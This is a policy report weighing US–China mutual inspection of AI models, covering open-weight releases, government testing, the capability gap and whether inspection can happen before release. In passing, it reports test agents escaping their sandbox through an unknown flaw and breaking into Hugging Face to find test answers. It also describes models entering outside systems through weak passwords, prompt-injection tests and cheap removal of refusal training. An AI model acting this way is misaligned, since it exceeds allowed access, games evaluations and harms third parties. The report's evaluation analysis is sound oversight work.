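Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI's programme is welcome but falls short of what Altman promised, because each organisation gets access only for a particular assessment. He also thinks neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has delivered fully employee-like access, because both have intellectual property to hide. Most of Anthropic's other evaluators have narrower terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, for example, is reviewing one part of a risk report and needs approval to publish.

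Under one of OpenAI's agreements, Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models during training. This may be a first, because it looks like white-box access to a closed model, which no outside evaluator was known to have piloted at the start of the year. However, Goodfire's findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz compares the arrangement to contract work.

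The companies also chose their evaluators, which concerns experts who doubt that such reviews can be independent. Accenture, which Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, already runs a joint business group with the company, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The Chinese government would be very unlikely to accept inspectors chosen and paid by Anthropic, and Anthropic would be very unlikely to let Chinese officials work in its offices on company laptops.

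Publication rules would also protect a developer much less against a rival state. Anthropic can show METR a sensitive record and later require METR to leave it out of the report. A Chinese inspector would report to Beijing, and no American company could redact that report, so the leak would occur as soon as the inspector read the record. Developers would therefore have to limit what inspectors see. They might prefer to have an organisation like METR do the examination and give both governments only its conclusions, but Beijing would have to be persuaded to trust an American nonprofit that works inside the company it is judging.

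## Do open-weight releases already give a rival what it would ask for?

An open-weight release gives every government white-box access to one model, which is deeper access than any government has publicly obtained to another country's closed model. It reveals much less about models the developer is still building or has decided not to release. Several leading Chinese developers publish the weights of their best models, while OpenAI and Anthropic keep theirs closed. American testers can therefore already examine Chinese models far more closely than Chinese testers can examine American ones. China could ask for credit for these releases in a negotiation, but its case is weak as long as its developers remain free to stop publishing weights.

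### What a download gives

A government that downloads a model can run the network test on its own machines for as long as it likes, without asking the developer's permission or revealing its attack scripts. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that users can host such models privately, with no data returning to the developer, and that the developer can't change or withdraw a copy already in use. For that model, the mutual privacy problem that Bucknall and colleagues described mostly disappears, because the developer no longer hides the internals or controls how anyone examines them.

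Inspectors can also fine-tune the model, search its internal activity, and cheaply remove its refusal training. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on China, puts the cost of stripping the safeguards from a recent Chinese model at a few thousand dollars of computing. A government can also keep the weights it downloads and study them again years later with better methods.

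Running a large model takes a lot of hardware, but a government can rent the servers. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. Compression reduces that to about 1.4 terabytes, which is still far too much for a home computer.

### What it leaves out

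Developers who publish weights often withhold the training data. NVIDIA's *moonshotai / kimi-k2-thinking*, a description of an earlier Moonshot model, lists the collection and labelling of the model's training data as "Undisclosed". Inspectors therefore can't check whether that data included the solution to a test.

Developers differ in how much of their own tooling they release with the weights. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, it also published a technical report and parts of its infrastructure, including tools for running AI agents at scale, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. Such tools help inspectors get the model's full performance, but Moonshot chose which parts of its infrastructure to share. An inspector with a right to see the rest would not depend on that choice.

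A release also rarely includes earlier checkpoints, the copies that a developer saves during training. These could show what a model was able to do before the developer restricted it. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the released model solves 81 per cent of the problems in one of the company's hacking tests, against 90.5 per cent for an unrestricted model. If Moonshot kept that unrestricted model, foreign governments have complete access only to the weaker model. They could fine-tune it to recover some of the lost skill, but they would have to guess how closely the result matched the unrestricted model.

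Developers also tend to publish the weights after the model is already in use. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its API in late October and published the weights in early November, so paying customers could use the model before any foreign inspector could examine the weights. A state that wanted warning of a dangerous model before its release would not get it this way.

### How governments have used the downloads

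CAISI, the American testing centre, has evaluated Chinese open-weight models since 2025. It began by comparing three DeepSeek models with American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to Longterm Wiki's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. In November 2025 it tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, adding a check on political censorship in four languages to its usual tests of hacking, software, science and mathematics.

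CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the best-documented case. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, ran them on its own cloud servers and never used Z.ai's service. It chose a compressed version because Z.ai appears to serve that version to customers, and it checked its setup by reproducing two of Z.ai's published scores. CAISI had the model build attacks on the part of Chrome that runs web-page code, solve hacking puzzles and rewrite programs in other languages. Testers also hid instructions in emails and documents to see whether they could hijack the model, and sent it 30 openly malicious requests. GLM-5.2 refused most of those requests, but it refused none of ten tasks that involved building an attack without an obviously malicious purpose.

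CAISI could have done nearly all of this through an ordinary API. It did not test a version of GLM-5.2 with the refusal training removed, so it describes its misuse results as a lower bound. Having the weights mainly let it control the setup and keep its questions private.

UK AISI's study of July 2026 tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in a similar way. The institute set them 70 hacking tasks, from beginner to expert level, with five attempts at each. It also ran them ten times on "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on an imitation corporate network of about 20 machines, which is close to the network test in this report. When DeepSeek's model refused a task, the testers tried again. They made no special effort to draw out hidden ability, so they say they probably underestimated both models slightly. They used other hosts, which the study doesn't name, instead of the developers' own services.

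The institutes also tested Kimi K3 together and published their results four days before Moonshot was due to release the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that Moonshot's hosting setup limited them to a few tests. Their overall score for the model's hacking ability comes from a single benchmark and has a wider margin of error than their scores for other models. Kimi K3 still completed "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts, a result that would interest any government with weakly defended networks.

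| Model | Tester and date of test or report | Where the model ran | Tasks | White-box methods reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | CAISI, November 2025 | Not stated | Eight ability benchmarks; censorship | None |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, April 2026 | CAISI's cloud servers | Nine ability benchmarks, some of them non-public | None |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, July 2026 | CAISI's cloud servers | Ability benchmarks; hijacking; refusals | None |
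| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, July 2026 | Not the developers' own services | 70 hacking tasks; imitation networks | None |
| Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI, July 2026 | Not stated | Building attacks; one imitation network | None |

Two governments could therefore have used every available white-box method, but they reported using none in their published evaluations. One likely reason is that they wanted to compare Chinese models with closed American ones, which requires running the same tests on both. White-box methods are also immature. UK AISI does mention that its Model Transparency team conducts some safety research that requires weights, and intelligence agencies may do more in secret. Still, this record suggests that white-box rights are worth less to an inspecting state today than their place on the ladder implies, and that privacy and unlimited time are worth more.

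Private testing let the Americans check a developer's claims. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about level with American models released two months earlier. CAISI included tests that DeepSeek had not reported, two of which used material that CAISI had kept private or obtained from a restricted set, and found the model closer to one released eight months earlier. A government that relied on DeepSeek's documents would have overestimated its rival.

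### Who can see whose models

CAISI can compare a downloaded Chinese model with American models whose developers have switched off their outer filters. Chinese testers have no equivalent access, because they can reach the leading American models only through services that OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer in mainland China. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect outputs from American models, and state testers could presumably try the same. But the models' safeguards would still be on, and the American company could log every question and close the accounts at any time.

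In September 2026, American officials could download Z.ai's newest open-weight model, whereas Anthropic had refused a Chinese request for Mythos. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported that the Z.ai model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview.

Some American models also have open weights, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and OpenAI's gpt-oss, so Chinese testers can download them. But gpt-oss is a poor guide to what OpenAI's closed models can do. In CAISI's tests, it solved 42.6 per cent of a set of real software problems, while the closed GPT-5 solved 63.0 per cent. A Chinese laboratory could learn from gpt-oss how OpenAI trains a model to refuse, but much less about how well OpenAI's best model can attack a network.

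### Has China already paid its share?

A Chinese negotiator could reasonably argue that China's open-weight releases already give the United States the access it would ask for. The American government has tested China's strongest open models for as long as it wanted and published the results, and it has given no comparable access in return. Chinese developers have also lost some secrecy, because anyone can study the design of a published model and build on it. Global Times (2026), a Chinese state-linked newspaper, presented the distribution of open models as a route to cooperation with the United States in November.

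The Americans could reply that China released the models for its own benefit. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that China's State Council, its cabinet, has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". The committee also describes a strategy of making foreign customers dependent on Chinese technology. Whether or not the committee is right about that strategy, Chinese companies gained users and influence by releasing their weights.

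Washington may not see the releases as a favour. They give criminals the same access they give CAISI, and UK AISI warns that releasing the weights of a model with dangerous hacking skills creates a permanent risk of misuse. The Department of Homeland Security has ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems, as Global Times also reports. CAISI is part of a civilian department, so it may need an exemption to test DeepSeek's next model on government systems.

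But the bigger weakness in China's case is that releasing one model's weights doesn't commit a company to releasing the next model's. Alibaba, whose Qwen family is the world's most downloaded, has already become less open. *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026) dates the change to September 2025, when Qwen3-Max became the company's first major model to launch without open weights. Alibaba said it would still publish models in "developer-friendly sizes". It kept to that policy in November 2026, when it launched its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, as a closed model and promised smaller versions later, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*. An American inspector who downloads one of those smaller models is in much the same position as a Chinese inspector with gpt-oss.

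Beijing might go further and limit foreign access to China's most advanced models, including open ones. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) carries a Reuters report from July that the commerce ministry had discussed such limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Officials had decided nothing, and the limits might apply only to future models. Such limits would be hard to reconcile with the State Council's wish for international influence, and Moonshot was still able to release Kimi K3.1 Pro openly four months after the report. China seems to want foreigners to use its models while it withholds its most sensitive capabilities, and Moonshot's removal of hacking data may be an early attempt to do both.

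This uncertainty affects how much a Chinese promise would be worth. Let *B* be what the United States would gain from examining China's next leading model through its weights, and *q* the probability that the developer would publish them anyway. A reliable promise of the same access adds

(1 − *q*)*B*.

The promise is worth seven tenths of *B* if *q* is 0.3, but only a tenth if *q* is 0.9, because the Americans would then almost certainly have got the weights without giving anything in return. Models that are already public add nothing to the promise's value, since China can't take them back.

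China can therefore demand more for its cooperation by closing its models, or by threatening to. The threat is fairly credible because Alibaba has shown that a company can close its flagship model for commercial reasons. But if China followed through, developers that depend on open releases to win foreign users would lose some of them. If the American government valued its current access, it would have some reason to offer a little in return before China decided whether to close its models, even though it owes nothing for past releases.

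The United States probably wouldn't want to reward China for continuing to publish models that can attack networks. It would do better to seek private access to closed models such as Qwen4-Max, which inspectors could examine without the weights becoming public. China would then be granting access to something the United States couldn't download, and it could fairly ask to examine a closed American model in return.

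## Is mutual access worth the same to a leading and a trailing state?

Mutual access would probably not be worth the same to both states. If the United States and China opened their closed models to each other on identical terms, the American side would give away more useful knowledge and learn less in return, at least in the fields where it leads. The Chinese side would have fewer secrets to lose, but it might have to reveal that its models are further behind than their developers claim. The imbalance depends on how deep the access goes and on the size of the gap, which most recent estimates put at about three to nine months.

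### A ledger for each side

In a mutual exchange, each state examines the other's model and opens its own. It gains from learning about dangers in the rival's model, and gains again if the rival believes what it says about its own. It also loses from what leaks. The ledger below separates the technique and capability that the rival can copy from the harm of exposing a weakness or losing any useful ambiguity. The entries are judgements, since nobody has tried such an exchange, and they assume that both sides open their best closed models to the same depth.

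| Entry | Side | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns about the rival's dangers | Leading | Little; its own older models had similar abilities | Some; shows what safeguards were hiding | More; may find backdoors or concealment |
| | Trailing | Much; a preview of attacks it may soon face | More; shows the model's ability without refusals | Most, if it has the experts to use the access |
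| Gains by being believed | Leading | Little; the rival will suspect hidden ability | Some | Most, though the methods are immature |
| | Trailing | Little | Some | Most, if the leader suspects deception |
| Leak cost from technique and capability | Leading | Small; mainly outputs that help a rival copy the model | Moderate; reasoning traces and details of the design | Very large if the rival gets the weights |
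| | Trailing | Close to nothing | Small | Small to moderate; efficient designs |
| Loses by exposing weakness or ending ambiguity | Leading | Jailbreaks; the true size of its lead | Flaws in its safeguards | Inputs that reliably defeat the model |
| | Trailing | The true size of the gap | The excuse that safeguards held the model back | Possible signs that it trained on the rival's outputs |

Deeper access increases the main drawback for the leading state. It also increases the main benefit, because only a thorough examination will convince a suspicious rival. For the trailing state, the main drawback is embarrassment, and much of it comes at the start, since a few days of black-box testing can show how far behind the state is. Deeper access adds comparatively little to that embarrassment.

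### An example in months

Suppose two states have the same rights to examine each other's AI models, and one is four months ahead. If an examination shows the trailing state a training method that saves it one month, the lead shrinks to three months. The leader may save no time by examining the trailing state's models, because its own engineers solved the same problems months ago.

If the lead were eight months, the same leak would erase only an eighth of it. If the time saved through repeated examinations simply added up, four examinations would erase a four-month lead unless the leader pulled further ahead in the meantime.

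The leader may save something from mutual access, since Chinese developers have had to manage with fewer chips. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to use than the most comparable American model on five of seven tests. UK AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, one long simulated attack cost $1.19 with DeepSeek's model and about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. American developers could learn from the designs that make these lower costs possible, but they don't need an inspection agreement to do so because DeepSeek publishes its weights and a technical report.

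### How large the gap is

Testers usually measure the gap by finding the most recent American or closed model that performed about as well as the Chinese or open-weight one and counting the months between their releases. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, did this in May 2026 with an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day from January to late May, it compared the best open-weight model with the earlier record holders and found an average lag of four months. CAISI and UK AISI have made their own estimates, and in October Epoch published a newer one for hacking, listed in its *Open-weight models*.

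| Estimate | What the testers compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed models, all fields together | 4 months; 6 on a stricter rule |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, five fields | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models | About 6 months overall; about 4 on hacking (from release dates) |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with closed models, hacking only | 4 to 7 months |
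| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models, hacking only | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch and UK AISI compare open-weight models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones. In the spring this distinction made little difference. Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max (Preview) scored 150.2 on Epoch's index, slightly below Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6 at 151.6. The distinction may matter more now that Alibaba keeps its flagship closed.

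The estimated gap also depends on how Epoch defines catching up. Epoch counts an open model as having caught up unless the older closed model is significantly better. If it required the open model to score higher, the estimate would rise from four months to six.

CAISI's May estimate differs mainly because of the tests it used. It treats models as pupils and tasks as exam questions. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the probability of success is

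1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))).

CAISI estimates the model abilities that best fit all the benchmark results and converts them to points. DeepSeek V4 Pro got 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 1,260, which means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times those of DeepSeek's model. The newsletter Interconnects objects that a few benchmarks hugely affect such scores. One is PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another language. DeepSeek's model scored 44 per cent on it and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

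Private tests have an advantage because developers can't tune their models to them. *How far behind are open models*, a comparison of public and private results, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private tests can overstate the gap, because testers often run Chinese models through outside hosts, which may serve a weaker version. CAISI avoided this problem by hosting DeepSeek's model itself.

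These estimates may understate the American lead because, as Epoch points out, leading closed developers don't always release their most capable models.

Other measures give very different results. In October the financial research firm Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at only 3 per cent, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year, according to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*. That figure comes from a single leaderboard, on which DeepSeek's best model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's scored 83.4. A percentage difference in scores can't be converted into months. In late November, Tom's Hardware reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Anthropic's leading model scored 65 on another index and Moonshot's scored 47. It suggested the gap could widen to nine months as the United States restricted chip rental and American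 developers made their models harder to copy.

A state can also lead in one field and trail in another. In July Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding (building the visible parts of websites and apps), according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later UK AISI and CAISI reported that the same model had gained full control of its target in none of 41 attack-building tasks, compared with an average of 20 for the most capable models. Developers choose which skills to train for, and good data is easier to find for some skills than for others. Some models also appear equal because the tests are easy. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96 per cent on one mathematics contest, which leaves little room to tell them apart.

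The relevant gap for an inspection agreement about hacking is therefore the gap in hacking ability, which these testers estimate at four to seven months. Losing one month would shrink the United States' lead by between a seventh and a quarter.

### The dispute over relative gains

Whether a state can accept an unequal exchange depends on whether it cares about its own gain or about its gain compared with its rival's. Political scientists argued over this around 1990. In *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988), Joseph Grieco criticised Keohane and others who saw cheating as the main obstacle to cooperation. Grieco thought states also fear a partner that keeps every promise, gains more from the deal and later uses the advantage against them. He wrote a state's utility as

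*U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*),

where *V* is here the state's own payoff, *W* is its partner's, and *k* measures how much it minds the difference. If an exchange of access is worth 3 to the leader and 5 to the trailing state, the leader's utility is 3 − 2*k*, and it refuses once *k* exceeds 1.5. Grieco expected *k* to be lower between allies than between adversaries. This fits the American record, since Washington let Britain test models for years without working out who gained more.

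Robert Powell replied in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) that states needn't care about the difference for its own sake. In his model each state wants only to do well itself, but a rival's larger gain becomes dangerous if the rival can use it to attack. Cooperation fails when states would lose so little by fighting that it is a real option, and becomes possible again when they would lose too much. A Chinese developer that saves a month on web design does the United States little military harm. A month saved on breaking into networks is more worrying, because states attack one another's networks in peacetime and lose fairly little by it. Powell's argument therefore gives the leading state most reason for caution about the abilities an agreement would most likely cover.

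Duncan Snidal argued in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) that the problem of relative gains is worst between two states and fades quickly as more states join, because a state that falls behind one partner may pull ahead of others. Adding states would be of limited help with AI access, because nearly all the leading developers are American or Chinese. In the extreme case where both governments care only about the gap between them, one side's gain is the other's loss, and no exchange of access could satisfy both.

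The two governments are probably not in that extreme case. Both would benefit from knowing that the other's AI agents won't break into hospitals unprompted, and neither could easily use that knowledge against the other. A leaked training method is much easier to use against the state that lost it. So even a government with a high *k* would find it easier to accept an exchange that reveals a lot about safety and very little about technique.

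### What the leader risks and gains

On 20 November, the day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent made an argument that supports refusing access. He said American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to the Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In June he had said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead, as the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026) records. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, put the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", as quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*.

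UK AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to repair their systems before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. If an examination of an American model helped Chinese developers publish a comparable one a month sooner, hospitals and banks everywhere, including in China, would have a month less to make repairs. The leader also can't take back a leaked method, whereas reassurance about one model loses much of its value when the next one is released. The United States can already download many Chinese models, so mutual access would give it information about only the rest.

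But Washington can't tell from its lead what a closed Chinese model can do, and the lead may make Beijing more dangerous. A government that fears its rival's models may cut safety tests to catch up, or try to steal their weights. If agents built with American models broke into a Chinese power company by accident, as agents broke into Hugging Face, Washington would badly want Beijing to believe it was an accident. Chinese testers who had already seen how those models behave might accept that explanation more readily. The trailing state has more to fear from its rival's models, so the leader probably gains more from being believed.

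The leader also has a reason to agree while it is ahead. If Bessent is right that a Chinese lead would mean no talks, the United States may find it harder to obtain inspection rights later, when it has less to offer and Chinese models are more dangerous. An agreement signed now could give it the right to examine those models.

Inspections could reassure Beijing only so far, though, because the leading American models are good at hacking, and an honest examination would confirm it. At best, inspectors could conclude that the safeguards work, or that a model doesn't attack networks without instructions. They would need grey-box or white-box access to trust that conclusion, and that access carries a higher risk of leaks. At present the United States has good reasons to refuse white-box access. It has much weaker reasons to refuse a short black-box test of a released model, because Beijing would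 learn little from it that a paying customer couldn't.

### What the trailing state risks and gains

A trailing state would learn a great deal from even shallow access. If China is four to seven months behind on hacking, today's American models show what its own developers may build next year, and what criminals may be able to do once someone publishes the weights of a similar model. Chinese officials could use that time to strengthen networks and draft rules. Chinese developers would also want to know how the American models work, which is why the American side would hesitate to grant access.

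The drawback is that the American inspectors would measure the gap for themselves. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between those of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and 4.8. On a software test that CAISI had built and kept private, the model was significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. A result like that can drive away a company's customers and investors and weaken a government's bargaining position. Chinese state media seem to value the appearance of near-parity. Four days after Bloomberg Intelligence published its 3 per cent estimate, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) repeated it and called it the lowest on record.

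The Soviet Union faced a similar problem in the late 1950s, when Nikita Khrushchev boasted of a missile force he barely had. Secrecy made the boast useful until American satellites photographed the launch sites. In October 1961 a senior Pentagon official, Roswell Gilpatric, announced that the United States was far ahead, and Khrushchev lost much of the leverage the bluff had given him.

China's open-weight releases leave less room for that kind of bluff, because anyone can test them. Ambiguity remains about unreleased models and closed flagships such as Qwen4-Max. It could hide strength as well as weakness, since a state that had quietly closed the gap might prefer its rival to stay complacent.

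Being found further behind might even help China. If American officials learned that they had more time than they thought, they would have less reason to rush. But they might also decide that they no longer needed a deal, and Beijing can't know beforehand how they would react. It would probably still gain from black-box access in both directions, because it would get an early warning in return for allowing a measurement that American testers can already partly make.

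### Ways to balance an unequal exchange

One remedy is balanced access, in which American inspectors would examine a closed Chinese model more deeply than Chinese inspectors examine an American one. This would help even out the two sides' losses, because the leader loses far more from deep access than the trailing state does. But Beijing would have to sign a text that openly gives it weaker rights.

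A rule that applied equally to both states could make the inequality less obvious. For example, the state whose model scored lower on an agreed test might have to grant deeper access to that model. Each state would then grant more access in the fields where it trails. The rule would also discourage developers from making their models underperform, since a low score would bring closer inspection. The burden would still fall mostly on China as long as the agreement covered only hacking.

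The side that gains more from the exchange could also compensate the other. If China gained a month, for example, it could do so through trade. The two governments are already discussing farm purchases and tariff cuts on $30 billion of non-sensitive goods in each direction, The Straits Times reports. Extra soybean sales wouldn't narrow the gap in AI, so they suit a government worried about relative gains. But the money would go to farmers while the leak would hurt an AI developer, so Washington would have to compensate the developer separately. American negotiators would also want most of the payment early, because China could later stop buying soybeans but the United States couldn't recover a leaked method.

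The United States might in turn offer China something to open a model that Americans can't download. Chips are an obvious choice, since 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China. But Nvidia's H200 is the best chip that Chinese companies may currently buy, and Bessent says they have ordered few of them, so more H200 licences would be a weak offer. Better chips would be worth much more to China, but by trading them for reassurance, the United States would give up some of the lead it wants to protect. The chips would help China catch up, perhaps by more months than an inspection would.

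The two states could also exchange test results without giving access to the models. Each would run an agreed test at home and tell the other only whether its model scored above or below a fixed limit. No techniques would leak, and the trailing state wouldn't have to reveal whether it was two months or a year from reaching the limit. But each side would have to trust the other's tests, and even inspectors who watched them in person might be shown the wrong model. Such results are most useful for a limit that neither side's models have reached. American models are already well past many of the limits one might set for hacking, and a report that they had exceeded another would do little to reassure Beijing.

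## Why is access before release harder to concede than access after it?

A state that lets a rival inspect an unreleased model reveals things few people outside the company know, including that the model exists, when it will come out and which attacks it makes possible. After release, customers find out much of this, so an inspection reveals less. But inspectors who wait for the release are too late to prevent some of the dangers they are looking for, and they never see a model that the developer keeps for its own use.

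### Four moments for an inspection

| Moment | What an examiner could still prevent | What the inspected side would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| During training | Further training towards a forbidden ability; any use of the finished model | That a large training run is under way, roughly when it will end, and much about the method |
| During internal use | Accidents caused by the company's own agents; use of the model to build its successor | That the model exists, what staff use it for, and abilities against which nobody has a defence ready |
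| Shortly before release | The release, or a release with weak safeguards | The release date, nearly final abilities and flaws in the safeguards |
| After release | Further harm if the model is closed; very little if anyone can download it | Little through black-box access, though deeper access still exposes technique |

An inspection during training tends to need deeper access than a later one because the examiner can test only an unfinished copy. If that copy fails the network test, the finished model may still pass it a month later, so the examiner would also want to see the training data and the plan for the rest of the run.

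Internal deployment begins when a company's own staff start using a model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) reports that companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request. Some internal systems can also change the company's code or start training runs, which an outside customer's chatbot could not do. A network test on a helpful-only version would show a rival what an attacker could do with it. But the result would soon be out of date, because a company can keep changing a model when no customers rely on a stable version.

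Shortly before release, the model is nearly final and inspectors can still ask for changes. The developer also has the most to lose from a delay. A competitor that learns the launch date can bring its own launch forward, and a foreign government that objects to the model can cost the developer weeks of sales.

### What a few weeks are worth

Suppose a new model can find an unknown flaw in software that hospitals use in both countries. An attacker and a defender would each find the flaw as soon as they got the model, and the defender would then need *p* days to repair it. If the attacker gets the model *a* days before the defender, the hospitals are exposed for

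*a* + *p* days.

If the defender gets the model *a* days before the attacker and needs *p* days to make repairs, it is exposed for *p* − *a* days, or not at all if *a* is at least as large as *p*. With a 30-day repair, the hospitals are exposed for nine days if the defender gets the model three weeks before the attacker, and for 51 days if it gets the model three weeks after.

A government that sees the model first can use it to find a software flaw, repair its own networks, and keep the flaw secret for use against a rival. It can also report the flaw to the software's maker, whose repair would protect both countries. The rival can't tell which it has done. Washington would therefore hesitate to admit Chinese inspectors while American hospitals were still repairing their networks, and Beijing would worry about every week in which only Americans had the model.

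Models under test have already found flaws of this kind. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that on 9 July 2026, an OpenAI agent used a previously unknown software flaw to escape its test environment and reach the internet. The agents being tested then broke into Hugging Face to look for the solution to their test.

Access to a model before release matters less when an attack needs no secret flaw. After the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its test runs and found three incidents in which its models had entered other organisations' systems through weak passwords and access points that required no login. A hospital can fix such weaknesses without seeing the model.

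Inspectors could also make an early test easier to concede by building the imitation network from purpose-written software with planted flaws. They would learn whether the model finds and exploits flaws without learning of any in a real hospital. The test would be somewhat less realistic, but that seems worth accepting to see the model a month earlier.

### The case for waiting, and what it misses

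A government reluctant to open its models early can fairly argue that it would give up much less by allowing inspection after release. By then, the model's existence is public and defenders may have had time to prepare. Inspectors can also test the version people actually use.

Access after release comes too late for many promises. If the two states have agreed not to release a model that can break into networks unaided, inspectors who find one on the market can only ask for its withdrawal. A promise about development is even harder to check. If the states had agreed not to let AI systems design their successors without human supervision, inspectors would find little evidence in the finished model of who or what had designed it.

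Developers can also use a model for a long time before releasing it. The best-documented example is GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI had the model internally for six months before its release, a period OpenAI reported spending on safety research, risk assessment and further development. More recent intervals are harder to establish because companies seldom publish when a model became useful to their staff. If American developers still took six months, a Chinese inspector who arrived on release day would be examining a model that the company had used for half a year and might already have replaced.

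Some models may never be released. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) asked researchers what companies would do with models capable of AI research. Of the 20 who answered clearly, half expected companies to keep such models internal and only a fifth expected a public release. The sample is small, but one participant gave a plausible commercial reason for keeping a model internal. A company might keep its largest model private so that competitors can't train on its outputs, and sell smaller models trained on those outputs. Inspectors with access only to released models would then see only the smaller ones.

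An unreleased model can still do harm outside the company that developed it. According to OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack, an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident" (quoted in Andrš, 2026, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*). An agreement limited to released models would not have covered that model.

Kwon and Casper point out that regulators can learn about a released product from many sources, including users, journalists and competitors, but learn almost nothing about internal use unless the company chooses to disclose it. Other industries give officials access much earlier. American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and drug companies submit their trial plans before testing begins. But those officials work for the company's own government and have no rival industry to help.

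### Does EU law reach a model before release?

Whether the European Commission can examine an unreleased model depends on whether the AI Act covers that model at all. Article 92 doesn't mention unreleased models, and the structured dialogue it allows about a developer's internal tests isn't an examination. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) nevertheless reported, when the Commission's enforcement powers took effect in August, that the Commission "can evaluate models before release". If so, the EU would have given other governments a legal template for early inspection.

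Much of the text of the EU's AI Act suggests that it doesn't apply to models before release. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or goes into service, except for testing in real-world conditions. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, a public guide to the Act, likewise explains that such activities before release fall outside the law.

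The other side relies partly on recital 97, in the Act's explanatory preamble, under which models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". The recital also treats a model as being on the market once its developer builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service. Pistillo argues that this could cover internal use, because companies usually build a model into a larger system before their staff work with it. An American developer might then be covered if its employees used such a system in a European office. It would have a better defence if it kept the system in San Francisco, unless someone used the system's outputs in Europe.

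Pistillo still calls it an open question whether the Act applies to a model used only internally, and lawyers who advise companies tend to be more sceptical. The law firm Weil's *Are you a GPAI model provider* answers "Generally, no", with exceptions for models that are essential to a product or service and for those that affect individuals' rights.

The Commission has taken both a broad and a narrow position on when its AI rules apply. In September it told Soares (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026) that developers' duties for a model run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Punto Informatico reports that in October a Commission official said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market. The official gave the Hugging Face attack as an example.

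The two statements are compatible if they mean that a developer selling a model in Europe must have managed its risks throughout training, and that the AI Office can check this afterwards. On that reading, officials have no clear right to examine the model while it is still being tested.

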